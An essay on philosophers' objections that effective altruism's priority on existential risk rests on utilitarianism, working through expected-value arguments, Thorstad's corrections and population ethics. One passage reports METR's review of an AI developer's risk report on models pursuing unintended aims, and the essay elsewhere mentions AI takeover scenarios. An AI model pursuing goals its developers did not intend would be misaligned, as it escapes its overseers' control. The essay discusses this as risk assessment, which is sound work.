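# Philosophers who object that effective altruism's focus on existential risk is utilitarian

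## Effective altruism, utilitarianism and the arguments for preventing extinction

Effective altruism is an outlook and a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then act on it. It took shape among philosophers at Oxford. In 2009 two of them, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, helped to found Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. In its early years, the movement mostly advised people to give to global poverty charities that did the most measurable good per dollar, such as those that supply insecticide-treated bednets to families in malarial regions.

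Many members have since turned to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most of them rank engineered pandemics and disasters caused by artificial intelligence (AI) highest among these risks. Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, reported in 2019 that 42 per cent of the effective altruists it surveyed had switched causes since joining. Of those, 57 per cent had left global poverty and 54 per cent had moved to the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

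Much of this shift rests on longtermism, a word that MacAskill and Ord coined around 2017. The weak form holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection with chapters by supporters and critics, defines longtermism in similar terms. The strong form makes the long-term future the chief priority. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends this view, holding that what matters most about people's actions today is their effect on the world a century or more from now.

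Several academic philosophers trace effective altruism's focus on existential risk to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Amia Srinivasan, reviewing MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* in 2015, objects to judging what matters from "the point of view of the universe", Henry Sidgwick's phrase for an impartial standpoint. Kieran Setiya, reviewing MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, objects to treating the happiness people would have as a reason to bring them into existence. Alice Crary, Lori Gruen and Carol Adams, in work from 2023, object that an impartial method hides the injustice that causes the suffering it measures, and Crary complains in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that longtermists let the number of future people "drown out current moral problems".

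Whether these objections apply to an argument for preventing extinction depends on the argument. There are at least three, and they have little in common.

### A worked example

In *The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya supposes that humanity lasts another million years, about as long as a typical mammalian species, at a tenth of its present population. If 800 million people are alive at any time and each lives a hundred years, there will be 8 trillion future people. He then compares saving a million lives today with reducing the probability of premature extinction by 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million.

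Comparing the two options requires calculating their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. In the same way, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 trillion lives has an expected value of 8 million lives, eight times the million lives the other option would save. Setiya points out that a utilitarian must take that chance and let the million die.

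If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the one-in-a-million cut in risk in Setiya's example is worth 8,000 lives, so saving the million is far better. For present lives alone to match the million, the cut must be at least 125 times as large, which is 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000. Somebody who can lower the risk by that much does not need to appeal to future generations, but somebody who can lower it by only a millionth does. Whether one must take a view about the unborn therefore depends on how far a given effort lowers the risk, which is an empirical question.

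### The large-future argument

According to the large-future argument, preventing extinction matters most because of the vast number of people who could live later. Greaves and MacAskill give the most careful version of this argument. They begin with three estimates of the expected number of future beings. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for some chance that humanity settles other star systems or that conscious digital minds come to exist. For the low estimate, 10¹⁸, they give these possibilities very little weight. For the restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, they assume that people stay on Earth for about a million years and then die out.

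A large future supports the argument only if someone can affect it, and the effects of most actions fade. Extinction, however, would last, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows about a putting green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Lowering the chance of extinction therefore makes a lasting difference.

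In the last step, Greaves and MacAskill take bednets as their benchmark for doing good in the near term, at about $4,000 per life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with the expected number of lives, or the equivalent in value, that $100 would save in three other fields.

| $100 spent on | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
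| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only AI work beats bednets in every column, but it also has the thinnest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative data exist for it. They start from surveys of experts, assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one in a hundred of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Some of the catastrophes they have in mind are takeovers in which a large population survives under bad rule, rather than extinctions.

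To accept these arguments, one must believe that well-being counts the same whenever it occurs, that a world with more good lives is better, other things equal, than a world with fewer, and that a tiny probability of an enormous good counts at its full expected value. One must also expect future lives to be good on the whole. A utilitarian of the usual kind accepts all of these premises. But they concern what makes outcomes good, not whether the right act is always the one with the best outcome. A person can accept them and still believe that rights, promises and family ties limit what anyone may do to bring about good outcomes.

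Longtermists know that the premise about more good lives is the vulnerable one. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity died out early, nobody would have missed out, so extinction is, as Greaves and MacAskill put it, "in itself at worst neutral". The intuition of neutrality, that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself, supports much the same conclusion. Greaves and colleagues concede that the case for reducing extinction risk "hangs on our moral view".

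### The present-lives argument

Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, and one can object to that without any theory about the unborn. Shulman and Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter of the 2025 collection, using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which government agencies already use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They avoid the large-future argument because they think it "overshoots". If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, which no democratic electorate would accept.

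Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a 17 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. On these figures, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is around 1 per cent, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

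They next estimate the cost of a package of measures for the United States: prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. The package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. If it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Agencies price such savings with the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million. At that value, the benefit is $646 billion even after a discount of 7 per cent a year for ten years, and about $517 billion of it goes to Americans already alive.

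The weakest part of the argument is the figure of 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley do not derive it; they call it a low bar and say that 0.5 is a better estimate. But the moral premises are very modest. They are that present people do not want to die, and that their government should spend on their safety what they would be willing to spend themselves. A utilitarian would find the calculation too narrow, because it leaves out the foreigners whom the package also protects.

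Cutting the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. A cut of 0.5 points would lower the cost to $16,000 per life. Both figures are far below the $7 million per life that a government will pay, but an effective altruist can save a life for $4,000 by donating to buy bednets. The present-lives argument therefore shows that rich countries spend far too little on preventing catastrophe, but it does not by itself show that a charitable donor should prefer this work to relieving poverty.

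If only people now alive count, whether AI safety is a better use of money than bednets depends on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation at $12,500 each, which is still worse than bednets. If their 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe is replaced with Ord's 10 per cent and everything else is kept the same, the cost per life falls to $125. A donor who agrees with Ord can therefore put AI safety ahead of bednets without counting any future people.

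### Reasons that add up no welfare

Some of the oldest reasons for wanting humanity to continue don't depend on adding up people's well-being. Toby Ord, one of longtermism's founders, gives one based on the past in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. Earlier generations developed agriculture, medicine, science and law and passed them on. Ord borrows Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, and a generation that let humanity end would fail to do its part in that partnership.

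In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what living people value. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks much of what people now do would come to seem pointless to them, such as starting a long search for a cure for cancer. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humanity becomes infertile but nobody dies early, so the present-lives argument gives no reason to object. Scheffler still thinks most people would find this a catastrophe, because their own projects depend on there being future people.

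Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the fitting response to something valuable in this way is to preserve it, as one might want to preserve a species. He does not think this gives anyone a reason to create extra people to increase total happiness. A passage on the site of Long Now Boston, a group that promotes long-term thinking, makes a similar point. It says that size "doesn't matter in itself" and that people should care about "the continuation of the human story", which still has injustice and ignorance to overcome.

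These reasons still hold if utilitarianism is false. Their weakness is that they don't include quantities. If the aim is to continue human history, it makes little difference whether 8 trillion or 8 quadrillion people would take part in it, and neither Scheffler nor Frick says whether a one-in-a-million chance of saving it is worth a million deaths. These reasons also support somewhat different policies. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges, which are well-stocked shelters from which a small group could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Refuges would save hardly any of the people now alive, so the present-lives argument barely supports them, but they look like an excellent investment to someone who wants humanity as such to continue.

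### What longtermists say they assume

Greaves and MacAskill explicitly assume total utilitarianism in their calculations, then ask whether their case for longtermism survives without each assumption. Aversion to risk tends to strengthen the case, because the work they consider prevents disasters. Giving extra weight to the worse off does not defeat it. Person-affecting views do remove the case for preventing extinction, as they admit, but they then turn to AI, arguing that if a large population will exist either way, making its lives better matters on nearly every view. This supports longtermism but not the large-future argument for preventing extinction, so a critic of that argument can consistently accept the point about AI.

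The argument for preventing extinction rests on two assumptions that its defenders cannot easily drop. The first is that well-being does not lose value merely because it lies in the future. The argument fails with even a modest yearly discount. The second is that expected value is still the right guide when probabilities are very small. Greaves and MacAskill count the worry that it becomes "fanatical" in such cases among the most plausible ways in which they might be wrong. People who are not utilitarians can accept both assumptions, and a utilitarian could in principle reject the second.

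The argument so far concerns which outcomes are best. Greaves and colleagues add an argument for a duty to act, aimed at people who reject consequentialism. They argue that one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and no serious side constraint stands in the way. A side constraint is a limit on what one may do to people even for the sake of a better outcome. They say that decisions about where to give and what career to follow meet all three conditions. In Singer's example of a shallow pond, nobody has to wade in and ruin their clothes to fetch a child's football, but anyone must wade in to save a drowning child. Greaves and colleagues argue that longtermist work resembles saving the child.

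A critic may reply that the child in the pond has much to lose, while each future person gains only a tiny improvement in prospects. On views like T. M. Scanlon's, small benefits to very many people do not together outweigh one person's grave claim. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the examples of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War and a citizen deciding whether to vote. Each makes almost no difference to any other individual, yet at least some such people plainly have a duty to act. This is a good answer, but they add in a footnote that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Setiya's choice comes much closer to that, since a million people now living will die.

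MacAskill does accept side constraints, which matters in one version of Setiya's example. If killing a million people would take 0.0001 per cent off the risk of extinction, utilitarians must approve of the killing, provided it has no other bad effects, but Greaves and MacAskill need not. They deny that strong longtermism would have justified the guillotine, because constraints as serious as the one against killing may be close to absolute and there is nearly always another way to achieve a similar good. But a constraint against killing does not protect people whom one merely fails to save. If a donor leaves the million to die and funds the prevention of extinction instead, nobody violates anyone's rights, and Greaves and MacAskill's reasoning still favours this choice. The critics mostly care about this second version, in which giving up consequentialism in the way longtermists offer to changes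 very little.

### Three meanings of "it is utilitarian"

The charge may be about people, namely that effective altruists worry about extinction because they are utilitarians. This is largely right on the facts. In the movement's 2019 survey, 80.7 per cent of respondents identified with consequentialism, especially the utilitarian kind, though the 2,513 respondents were not a random sample (Rethink Charity 2019). A later study, *Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism*, compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public. Both groups of altruists showed more impartial concern for others than the public did. The effective altruists endorsed utilitarian principles more strongly than the organ donors did, including the principle that one may harm some people to help a greater number.

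Yet utilitarian convictions do not reliably lead people to focus on extinction. Singer, the movement's most famous utilitarian, has doubts about longtermism. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company, surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical AI safety. As a group, they rated AI and existential risk as less promising causes than global health or animal welfare, and they viewed the movement's shift towards longtermism slightly negatively. The company recruited them through posts on two online forums, so the result is only suggestive. In any case, people's motives for holding a view cannot show that the view is false.

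A more serious form of the charge is that the case for preventing extinction depends on a utilitarian premise. This is partly true of the large-future argument, which depends on a claim about the value of additional lives that total utilitarians accept and many other philosophers reject. It is untrue of the present-lives argument, and plainly untrue of the reasons Scheffler and Frick give.

The objection may instead be to effective altruism's method. Setiya grants that effective altruists "need not be utilitarians" about morality as a whole and that they respect other people's rights. But he also calls them "inveterate quantifiers" who become utilitarian when deciding where to donate, adding up benefits, subtracting harms and weighing the odds. Anyone who dislikes this way of thinking will also dislike it in Shulman and Thornley, who put a monetary value on American lives, even though their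 argument does not depend on the unborn. On this reading, the objection applies to far more than longtermism, including funding for bednets and much of what transport departments do. People who reject the method altogether may still want humanity to survive, for Scheffler's reasons or Frick's, but they will have no calculation that ranks its survival above a malaria programme.

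## Srinivasan's objection to calculating from no one's point of view

*Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, Srinivasan's 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, is mostly about the book's main subjects, charity and careers. Extinction comes up about halfway through, when Srinivasan discusses a three-day conference that effective altruists held that summer at Google's headquarters in California. According to Dylan Matthews, a journalist who attended, talk of existential risk dominated much of the conference. Srinivasan takes this as a sign of what goes wrong when people let a calculation decide what matters.

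### Bostrom's sum

The calculation comes from Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who popularised the idea of existential risk. Bostrom estimated that 10⁵² people could live in the future if humanity masters interstellar travel and learns to upload minds to computers. If this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, that still leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, a probability of 10⁻²⁰, would then save 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives in expectation.

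Srinivasan gives the benefit as a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people now alive. That is only 10²⁰ lives, too few by a factor of ten billion. The error comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which has the same ratio, as a reader pointed out in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a thread on an effective altruist forum. An error of that size would ruin most cost-benefit analyses, but it doesn't change the verdict here, which is a good reason to be uneasy about the method.

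Srinivasan herself objects that people can use such a model to reach the conclusion they already wanted. Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who all made fortunes in technology, were major funders of research on existential risk, and most people would like to believe that their own field is overwhelmingly important to humanity.

This doesn't refute any premise of the large-future argument, since none of them depends on who likes the conclusion. It does give a reason to distrust the numbers used in the argument, since nobody can measure a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and someone with a stake in the conclusion could just as easily have chosen a different number. But the complaint fits effective altruism's donors better than its members, many of whom focused on global poverty before turning to existential risk. Srinivasan also writes that the upshot is more money for computers, but this confuses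 research on making AI safe with building more AI.

Later versions of the argument do not need such extreme figures. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ expected future beings, cutting the risk by 10⁻²⁰ would save 10,000 lives, far fewer than a billion. But the cut they expect from $1 billion of AI work is a million billion times as large as Bostrom's. Even so, a $100 donation lowers the risk by only one part in a trillion, so the donor still has to decide whether to trust expected value when the chance of making a difference is tiny.

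### Thorstad's corrections

Someone who shares none of Srinivasan's doubts about impartial calculation can still think these sums are wrong. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) assumes for the sake of argument that more good lives make the world better and that an act's value depends broadly on its consequences, but argues that longtermists have overestimated the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude.

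One of their mistakes concerns the period over which the risk is cut. In a case that Bostrom calls conservative, a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million is worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that this works only if the cut applies to the risk over the whole billion years. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ, which shrinks quickly as N grows. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must stay below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put it at 15 to 20 per cent for this century, and people alive today can do little about the risk a thousand centuries from now.

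If they can lower only their own century's risk, the dangers of later centuries limit what they achieve. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect to last about four centuries beyond this one. In Setiya's example, with 800 million people in each future century, that means 3.2 billion future lives instead of 8 trillion. A one-in-a-million cut in this century's risk then saves 3,200 future lives in expectation, fewer than the 8,000 it saves among people now alive. The future lives outweigh the million people the other option would save only if the risk in later centuries is below about 0.08 per cent per century.

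Thorstad makes the same correction to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who supposed that $250 billion would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level. On their most favourable figures, this would buy a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. Once Thorstad includes a total risk of 20 per cent per century and counts only the benefit within this century, the price rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for good global health charities. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's other two sets of figures, the corrected price is at least $35,000.

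Longtermists also tend to assume that humanity will grow to fill whatever space it has. MacAskill pictures the future as five million stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. But birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and many demographers expect the population to shrink after about 2100. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which no more than thirty billion people are still to be born. That is three stick figures, or fewer than four future people for each person now alive. Thorstad accepts that projections over several centuries are very uncertain, but his point requires only that the population stay well below the most that the Earth could support.

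Settling other planets makes the large-future argument stronger, though less than one might expect. Christian Tarsney models a future in which people start spreading outwards at a tenth of the speed of light a thousand years from now. In this model, preventing extinction is better than spending on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad adds the assumption that each colony needs a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15 per cent.

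Longtermists have one good answer, which is that the risk may be high now but soon drop and stay very low, in which case the enormous numbers would apply again. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and notes that MacAskill has given reasons to doubt it. Thorstad also mostly leaves out digital minds, on which Bostrom's 10⁵² depends, so he has not refuted that figure. But he has shown that a utilitarian can reject the large-future argument on factual grounds, so utilitarianism alone doesn't lead anyone to put preventing extinction first.

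### AI risk since 2015

Srinivasan wrote of a "hypothetical" risk that people had an extremely remote chance of doing anything about. In 2015 that fairly described the calculation in the review. By late 2026, outside researchers were assessing the danger from particular AI systems. In October METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had claimed that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

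Such reassurance lasts only as long as the models remain limited, so "hypothetical" no longer describes the risk well. Two parts of Srinivasan's doubt remain, because a catastrophe need not cause extinction and METR's review does not establish how much a given donation would lower the risk.

A higher risk also strengthens the present-lives argument for preventing extinction much more than the large-future argument. When the risk is higher, work that removes a given fraction of it saves more people now alive. But on Thorstad's model, if every century is as dangerous as this one, humanity has a short future, so there are fewer later lives to save.

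### The most good, or some good

Srinivasan's next objection is about how much effective altruists ask of people. In 1972 Singer argued that a Westerner who buys luxuries instead of giving to the poor is like someone who walks past the drowning child in the pond. If that is right, buying even a second pair of shoes may be wrong. MacAskill, however, tells readers that a "cushy lifestyle" is fine so long as they donate a lot. Srinivasan replies that MacAskill must choose between two positions. If he holds that people must do the most good they can, they have to overhaul their lives. If he holds that they need only try to make things better, every decent person already agrees, and effective altruism offers no new moral insight.

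A position in between is that people may decide for themselves how much to give, but should give it where it does the most good. Many decent people reject this. Rubenstein, in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (2016), describes Carol Sue Snowden, a librarian in Columbus, Ohio, who lived frugally and left more than $1 million to the city's library and seven local schools. Most people would admire this, but effective altruists think Snowden should have given the money elsewhere. The dilemma therefore fails as Srinivasan states it. It is also about how much people owe, so it has no bearing on whether they should put preventing extinction ahead of fighting malaria.

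### The friend and the hospital

Srinivasan's deeper objection is to the standpoint from which effective altruists decide. Suppose someone can spend a few hours either consoling a bereaved friend or earning money for an effective charity. A moderate effective altruist will allow them to console the friend, provided they do enough good at other times. Srinivasan thinks this gets the reason wrong, and that they should console the friend "because it's your friend that is in distress", whether or not they do enough good at other times.

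The other example is MacAskill's visit to the Hamlin Fistula Hospital in Addis Ababa, where he hugged the patients and they thanked him for coming. He later decided not to give to the hospital's main charitable backer, because his money could do more good elsewhere. He called it "arbitrary" that he had seen this problem up close, and wrote that favouring these women would be unfair to the people he could have helped more. Srinivasan answers that everyone's family, friends and neighbours are arbitrary in the same way, and that such accidents come to matter morally once they are part of a person's life. She adds that it is also unfair that the women have a condition too expensive to be "worth" treating. In her view, MacAskill is trying to judge from what Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, but people can only act from their own point of view.

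Srinivasan's argument closely resembles the integrity objection that Bernard Williams set out in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), though Srinivasan does not mention him. Williams describes George, a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. A colleague can get him well-paid work in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, somebody else will do the research. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams objects that this treats George's deepest commitments as one more set of preferences to add to everyone else's, when they are what make his actions his own.

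MacAskill once defended careers in banking much as George's utilitarian adviser would. He argued that if one person turned the job down, another would take it and do the same harm without donating the salary. He compared the philanthropic banker to Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis and saved 1,200 Jews. MacAskill and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, have since retreated from this defence, partly because an extra applicant may increase the number of bankers. Srinivasan thinks the argument was wrong even if the economics was right, because what people do with their lives matters, as well as what happens as a result.

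This objection doesn't affect much of the case for preventing extinction. People who put their friends first have an excellent reason to prevent extinction, since it would kill their friends. Scheffler's reasons also start from a person's own projects. The objection applies more to the large-future argument, because nobody has friends among the people who will live a million years from now. But partiality alone doesn't defeat that argument either. Even if a friend's life counts a million times as much as a stranger's, 10³⁰ expected strangers still outweigh the friend. Srinivasan would have to deny that strangers' interests add up in this way, and she doesn't argue for that in the review.

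McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, replies that Srinivasan and others are repeating Williams's objections to utilitarianism, and that effective altruism does not depend on utilitarianism. He grants that many or even most effective altruists are utilitarians. But in his early argument, Singer started from one widely held intuition and asked people to be consistent, and Peter Unger argued for similar conclusions in *Living High and Letting Die* without relying on any moral theory. *Effective Justice* (2020) likewise aims to base effective altruism on minimal assumptions, including that reasons to benefit others impartially at least sometimes outweigh all other reasons.

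This is a good defence of giving to the poor. It also applies to the present-lives argument, because the eight billion people whom extinction would kill are in the same position as the drowning child. But it does not apply to the unborn, since one can consistently pull a child out of a pond and see no reason to bring more children into existence. McMahan does not discuss extinction, so his reply does not answer the review's passage on existential risk.

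McMahan also argues that the appeal to one's own point of view would excuse too much. If having my own life and projects exempts me from saving a stranger, it should also exempt me from the duty not to kill one, if the killing mattered as much to my projects. This argument works against anyone who relies on the importance of personal projects alone. But most people also think that killing is worse than failing to save, and Srinivasan fits that view by emphasizing what a person does over what happens because of it. Srinivasan also isn't asking for an exemption in the case of the friend, since one ought to stay. McMahan is right that there must be some limit to what personal projects can excuse. Without one, a person with absorbing projects could walk past the child drowning in the pond, and Srinivasan does not say where the limit lies.

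### Individuals and institutions

Srinivasan ends her review with the political objection that MacAskill says little about debt, trade, imperialism or the exploitation of labour, which she considers the deep sources of global misery. She argues that effective altruists take the world as given and ask what one more person can do, so they leave its institutions as they are. Dietz and others call this the institutional critique, and Crary later extended it.

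Srinivasan concedes that nothing in the principles of effective altruism requires this. If revolution against capitalism would do the most good, effective altruists should support it, as Engels did by working at a mill to fund Marx. But she doubts that anyone could calculate the expected value of a revolution, which might leave people and society unrecognisable, the way MacAskill did for an Oxford student deciding whether to enter politics. He started from the odds of such a student becoming an MP, about one in thirty, and estimated the expected value of running at £8 million. Her point is stronger when compared with Bostrom's calculation, because someone willing to estimate the value of uploaded minds spread across the galaxy can hardly refuse to consider a different economic system because its value is too uncertain.

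McMahan accepts the description but denies that it is a fault. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes, and individuals have to decide what to do given what others will actually do. He thinks some people should work on institutions while others relieve suffering directly, and he compares the second group to doctors who treat the wounded, whom nobody blames for not abolishing war. He takes more seriously the factual claim, made by some economists, that foreign aid can help dictators stay in power.

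Brian Berkey answers critics of effective altruism by considering two cases, according to Dietz's summary in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (2019). If my efforts would help to bring about a valuable reform, effective altruism already recommends them. If they would achieve nothing because too few others will join in, it is unreasonable to tell me to spend my money on the reform while people I could have helped go without.

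Dietz answers with an example in which two donors can each give either to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands cash to very poor people, or to a group that lobbies against limits on immigration. The group succeeds only if both donate to it.

| People who escape poverty | Second donor gives cash | Second donor funds the lobby |
|---|---|---|
| First donor gives cash | 2 | 1 |
| First donor funds the lobby | 1 | Millions |

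If both give cash, each has done the most good possible given the other's choice, because a single donation to the lobby achieves nothing. Yet together they have left millions of people in poverty. Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete and that its followers should also ask what they can do as a group. Each should be willing to play a part in the best joint plan when the others are likely to do the same.

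This is a gap in McMahan's reply, since people can sometimes agree on what each of them will do. But it is a much milder criticism than Srinivasan's. Dietz keeps the aim of doing the most good and changes only who pursues it, so a utilitarian could accept all of his argument. He admits that it is hard to tell whether effective altruists were missing any such opportunity. Members of Giving What We Can had donated about $25 million when he wrote, while Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election despite outspending Donald Trump by about $370 million. Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, finds Dietz's version unpromising and suggests that critics instead examine the movement's working assumptions, such as the assumption that each further dollar spent on a cause does less good than the last. Such assumptions can steer donors away from politics, where a campaign may achieve nothing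 until it is large enough to win.

Rubenstein thinks effective altruists can correct a bias towards results that are easy to measure by accepting more uncertainty in return for a larger expected benefit. She finds it harder to see how they could correct their habit of viewing the world in terms of individual welfare instead of power and domination.

None of this counts against trying to prevent extinction. Most of the measures Shulman and Thornley propose are for governments to carry out, and someone who blames capitalism for global poverty may blame it for reckless AI development too. The institutional critique bears on how people should reduce the risk and whether they overlook political causes that would do as much good.

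## Setiya's objection to counting possible people

In *The New Moral Mathematics*, published in the *Boston Review* in August 2022, Setiya concedes McMahan's point against Srinivasan that effective altruists need not be utilitarians about morality as a whole, and makes a narrower objection. MacAskill bases longtermism on three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. Setiya thinks most people who worry about climate change would accept all three. But MacAskill also concludes that we should try to ensure that "future civilization will be big", which requires a claim about the value of creating people as well as one about treating them well. Claims about the value of creating people belong to population ethics, the study of how to judge outcomes that differ in who exists and how many.

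MacAskill acknowledges this in a passage that Crooked Timber (2023) quotes, calling population ethics "crucial for longtermism" because how bad the end of civilisation would be depends heavily on it. But the passage comes more than halfway through the book. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, complains that the opening chapter oversimplifies the matter by comparing people far away in time with people far away in space. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, whereas most people of the far future are hypothetical. Plant thinks the accurate premise would have been "hypothetical people count", which readers might not have accepted so readily.

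### Neutral does not mean equal

Setiya defends the intuition of neutrality, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up in 1973 with the slogan that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The neutrality covers only the new life itself, so the effects a child may have on others, such as delighting its grandparents or straining the family's budget, still count. If the intuition is right, the number of future people, 8 trillion in Setiya's example, does not strengthen the case for preventing extinction.

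MacAskill's main argument against neutrality concerns a prospective parent with three options: no child, a child who will suffer from migraines, or a different child who will not. Suppose the child with migraines would have a welfare of 60 and the other child 90. If having no child is exactly as good as having either child, then having the child at 60 is exactly as good as having the child at 90. That is absurd, so at most one level of welfare can be neutral, and any life above that level improves the world. Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, calls this a "characteristically bad argument", but it is valid if "neutral" means "equally good".

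Setiya denies that it means this. In his view the two options, no child and a child whose life goes well enough, are "on a par", a relation that the philosopher Ruth Chang introduced. Yeoh (2024) explains in *Ruth Chang* that Chang rejects the assumption that one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another. Setiya's example is the choice between being a philosopher and being a poet, neither of which is the better life. If they were exactly equal, a small pay rise for philosophers would make philosophy the better choice, but it does not. The better-paid philosopher is better off than the worse-paid one, yet both careers are on a par with poetry.

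Children can be compared in the same way. In *Neutrality about creating good lives*, Steele (2022) imagines two people with welfare 2 and 3, and a possible third with welfare 4 or 5. Adding the third person at 5 is better than at 4, but neither is better or worse than adding nobody. MacAskill's inference needs a relation that carries over from one pair to the next. Parity, unlike equality, does not carry over, so Setiya's reply succeeds.

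People are usually glad they were born, and parents are glad to have their children, which may seem to show that a new life improves the world. Setiya answers that once someone is born "you should welcome their existence as a good thing", but that you need not have thought beforehand that it would improve the world. A reviewer for City Journal asks how adding something good, with nothing bad attached, could fail to be an improvement.

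Johann Frick answers that our reasons to make people happy are conditional on their existing, much as our reasons to keep a promise are conditional on having made it. It is good to keep promises, but nobody should make extra promises just to keep them. The comparison also explains why it is wrong to create a miserable life even if there is no reason to create a happy one, since it is wrong to make a promise one is bound to break.

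### The repugnant conclusion

Setiya rejects the main alternative to neutrality, the total view, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the well-being in it. A utopia of 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 90, has a total of 900 billion. A crowded world of a trillion people, each with a welfare of 1 and a life barely worth living, has a total of 1,000 billion, so on the total view it is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers reject the total view because of it.

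MacAskill does not think it does. He and 28 others signed a statement that a theory's leading to this conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject it. According to Plant, he settles on a slightly different view, that a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a "low but positive critical level". If the level is 5, each person in the crowded world counts as minus 4, and utopia is far better. But a trillion people at 6 would each count as plus 1, for a total of a trillion against utopia's 850 billion, so a milder version of the problem returns. A higher level would reduce the problem further but also weaken the case for longtermism, because fewer future lives would count as improvements.

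The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell points out that neutrality doesn't solve the problem either. Setiya can say that the crowded world is no better than utopia, but not that it is worse, because the two are merely on a par. This holds even if everyone in utopia would also live in the crowded world. Steele gives a general recipe that shows why:

| World | People | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
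| Utopia | 10 billion at 90 | 900 billion |
| Utopia with additions | 10 billion at 90, 990 billion at 0.1 | 999 billion |
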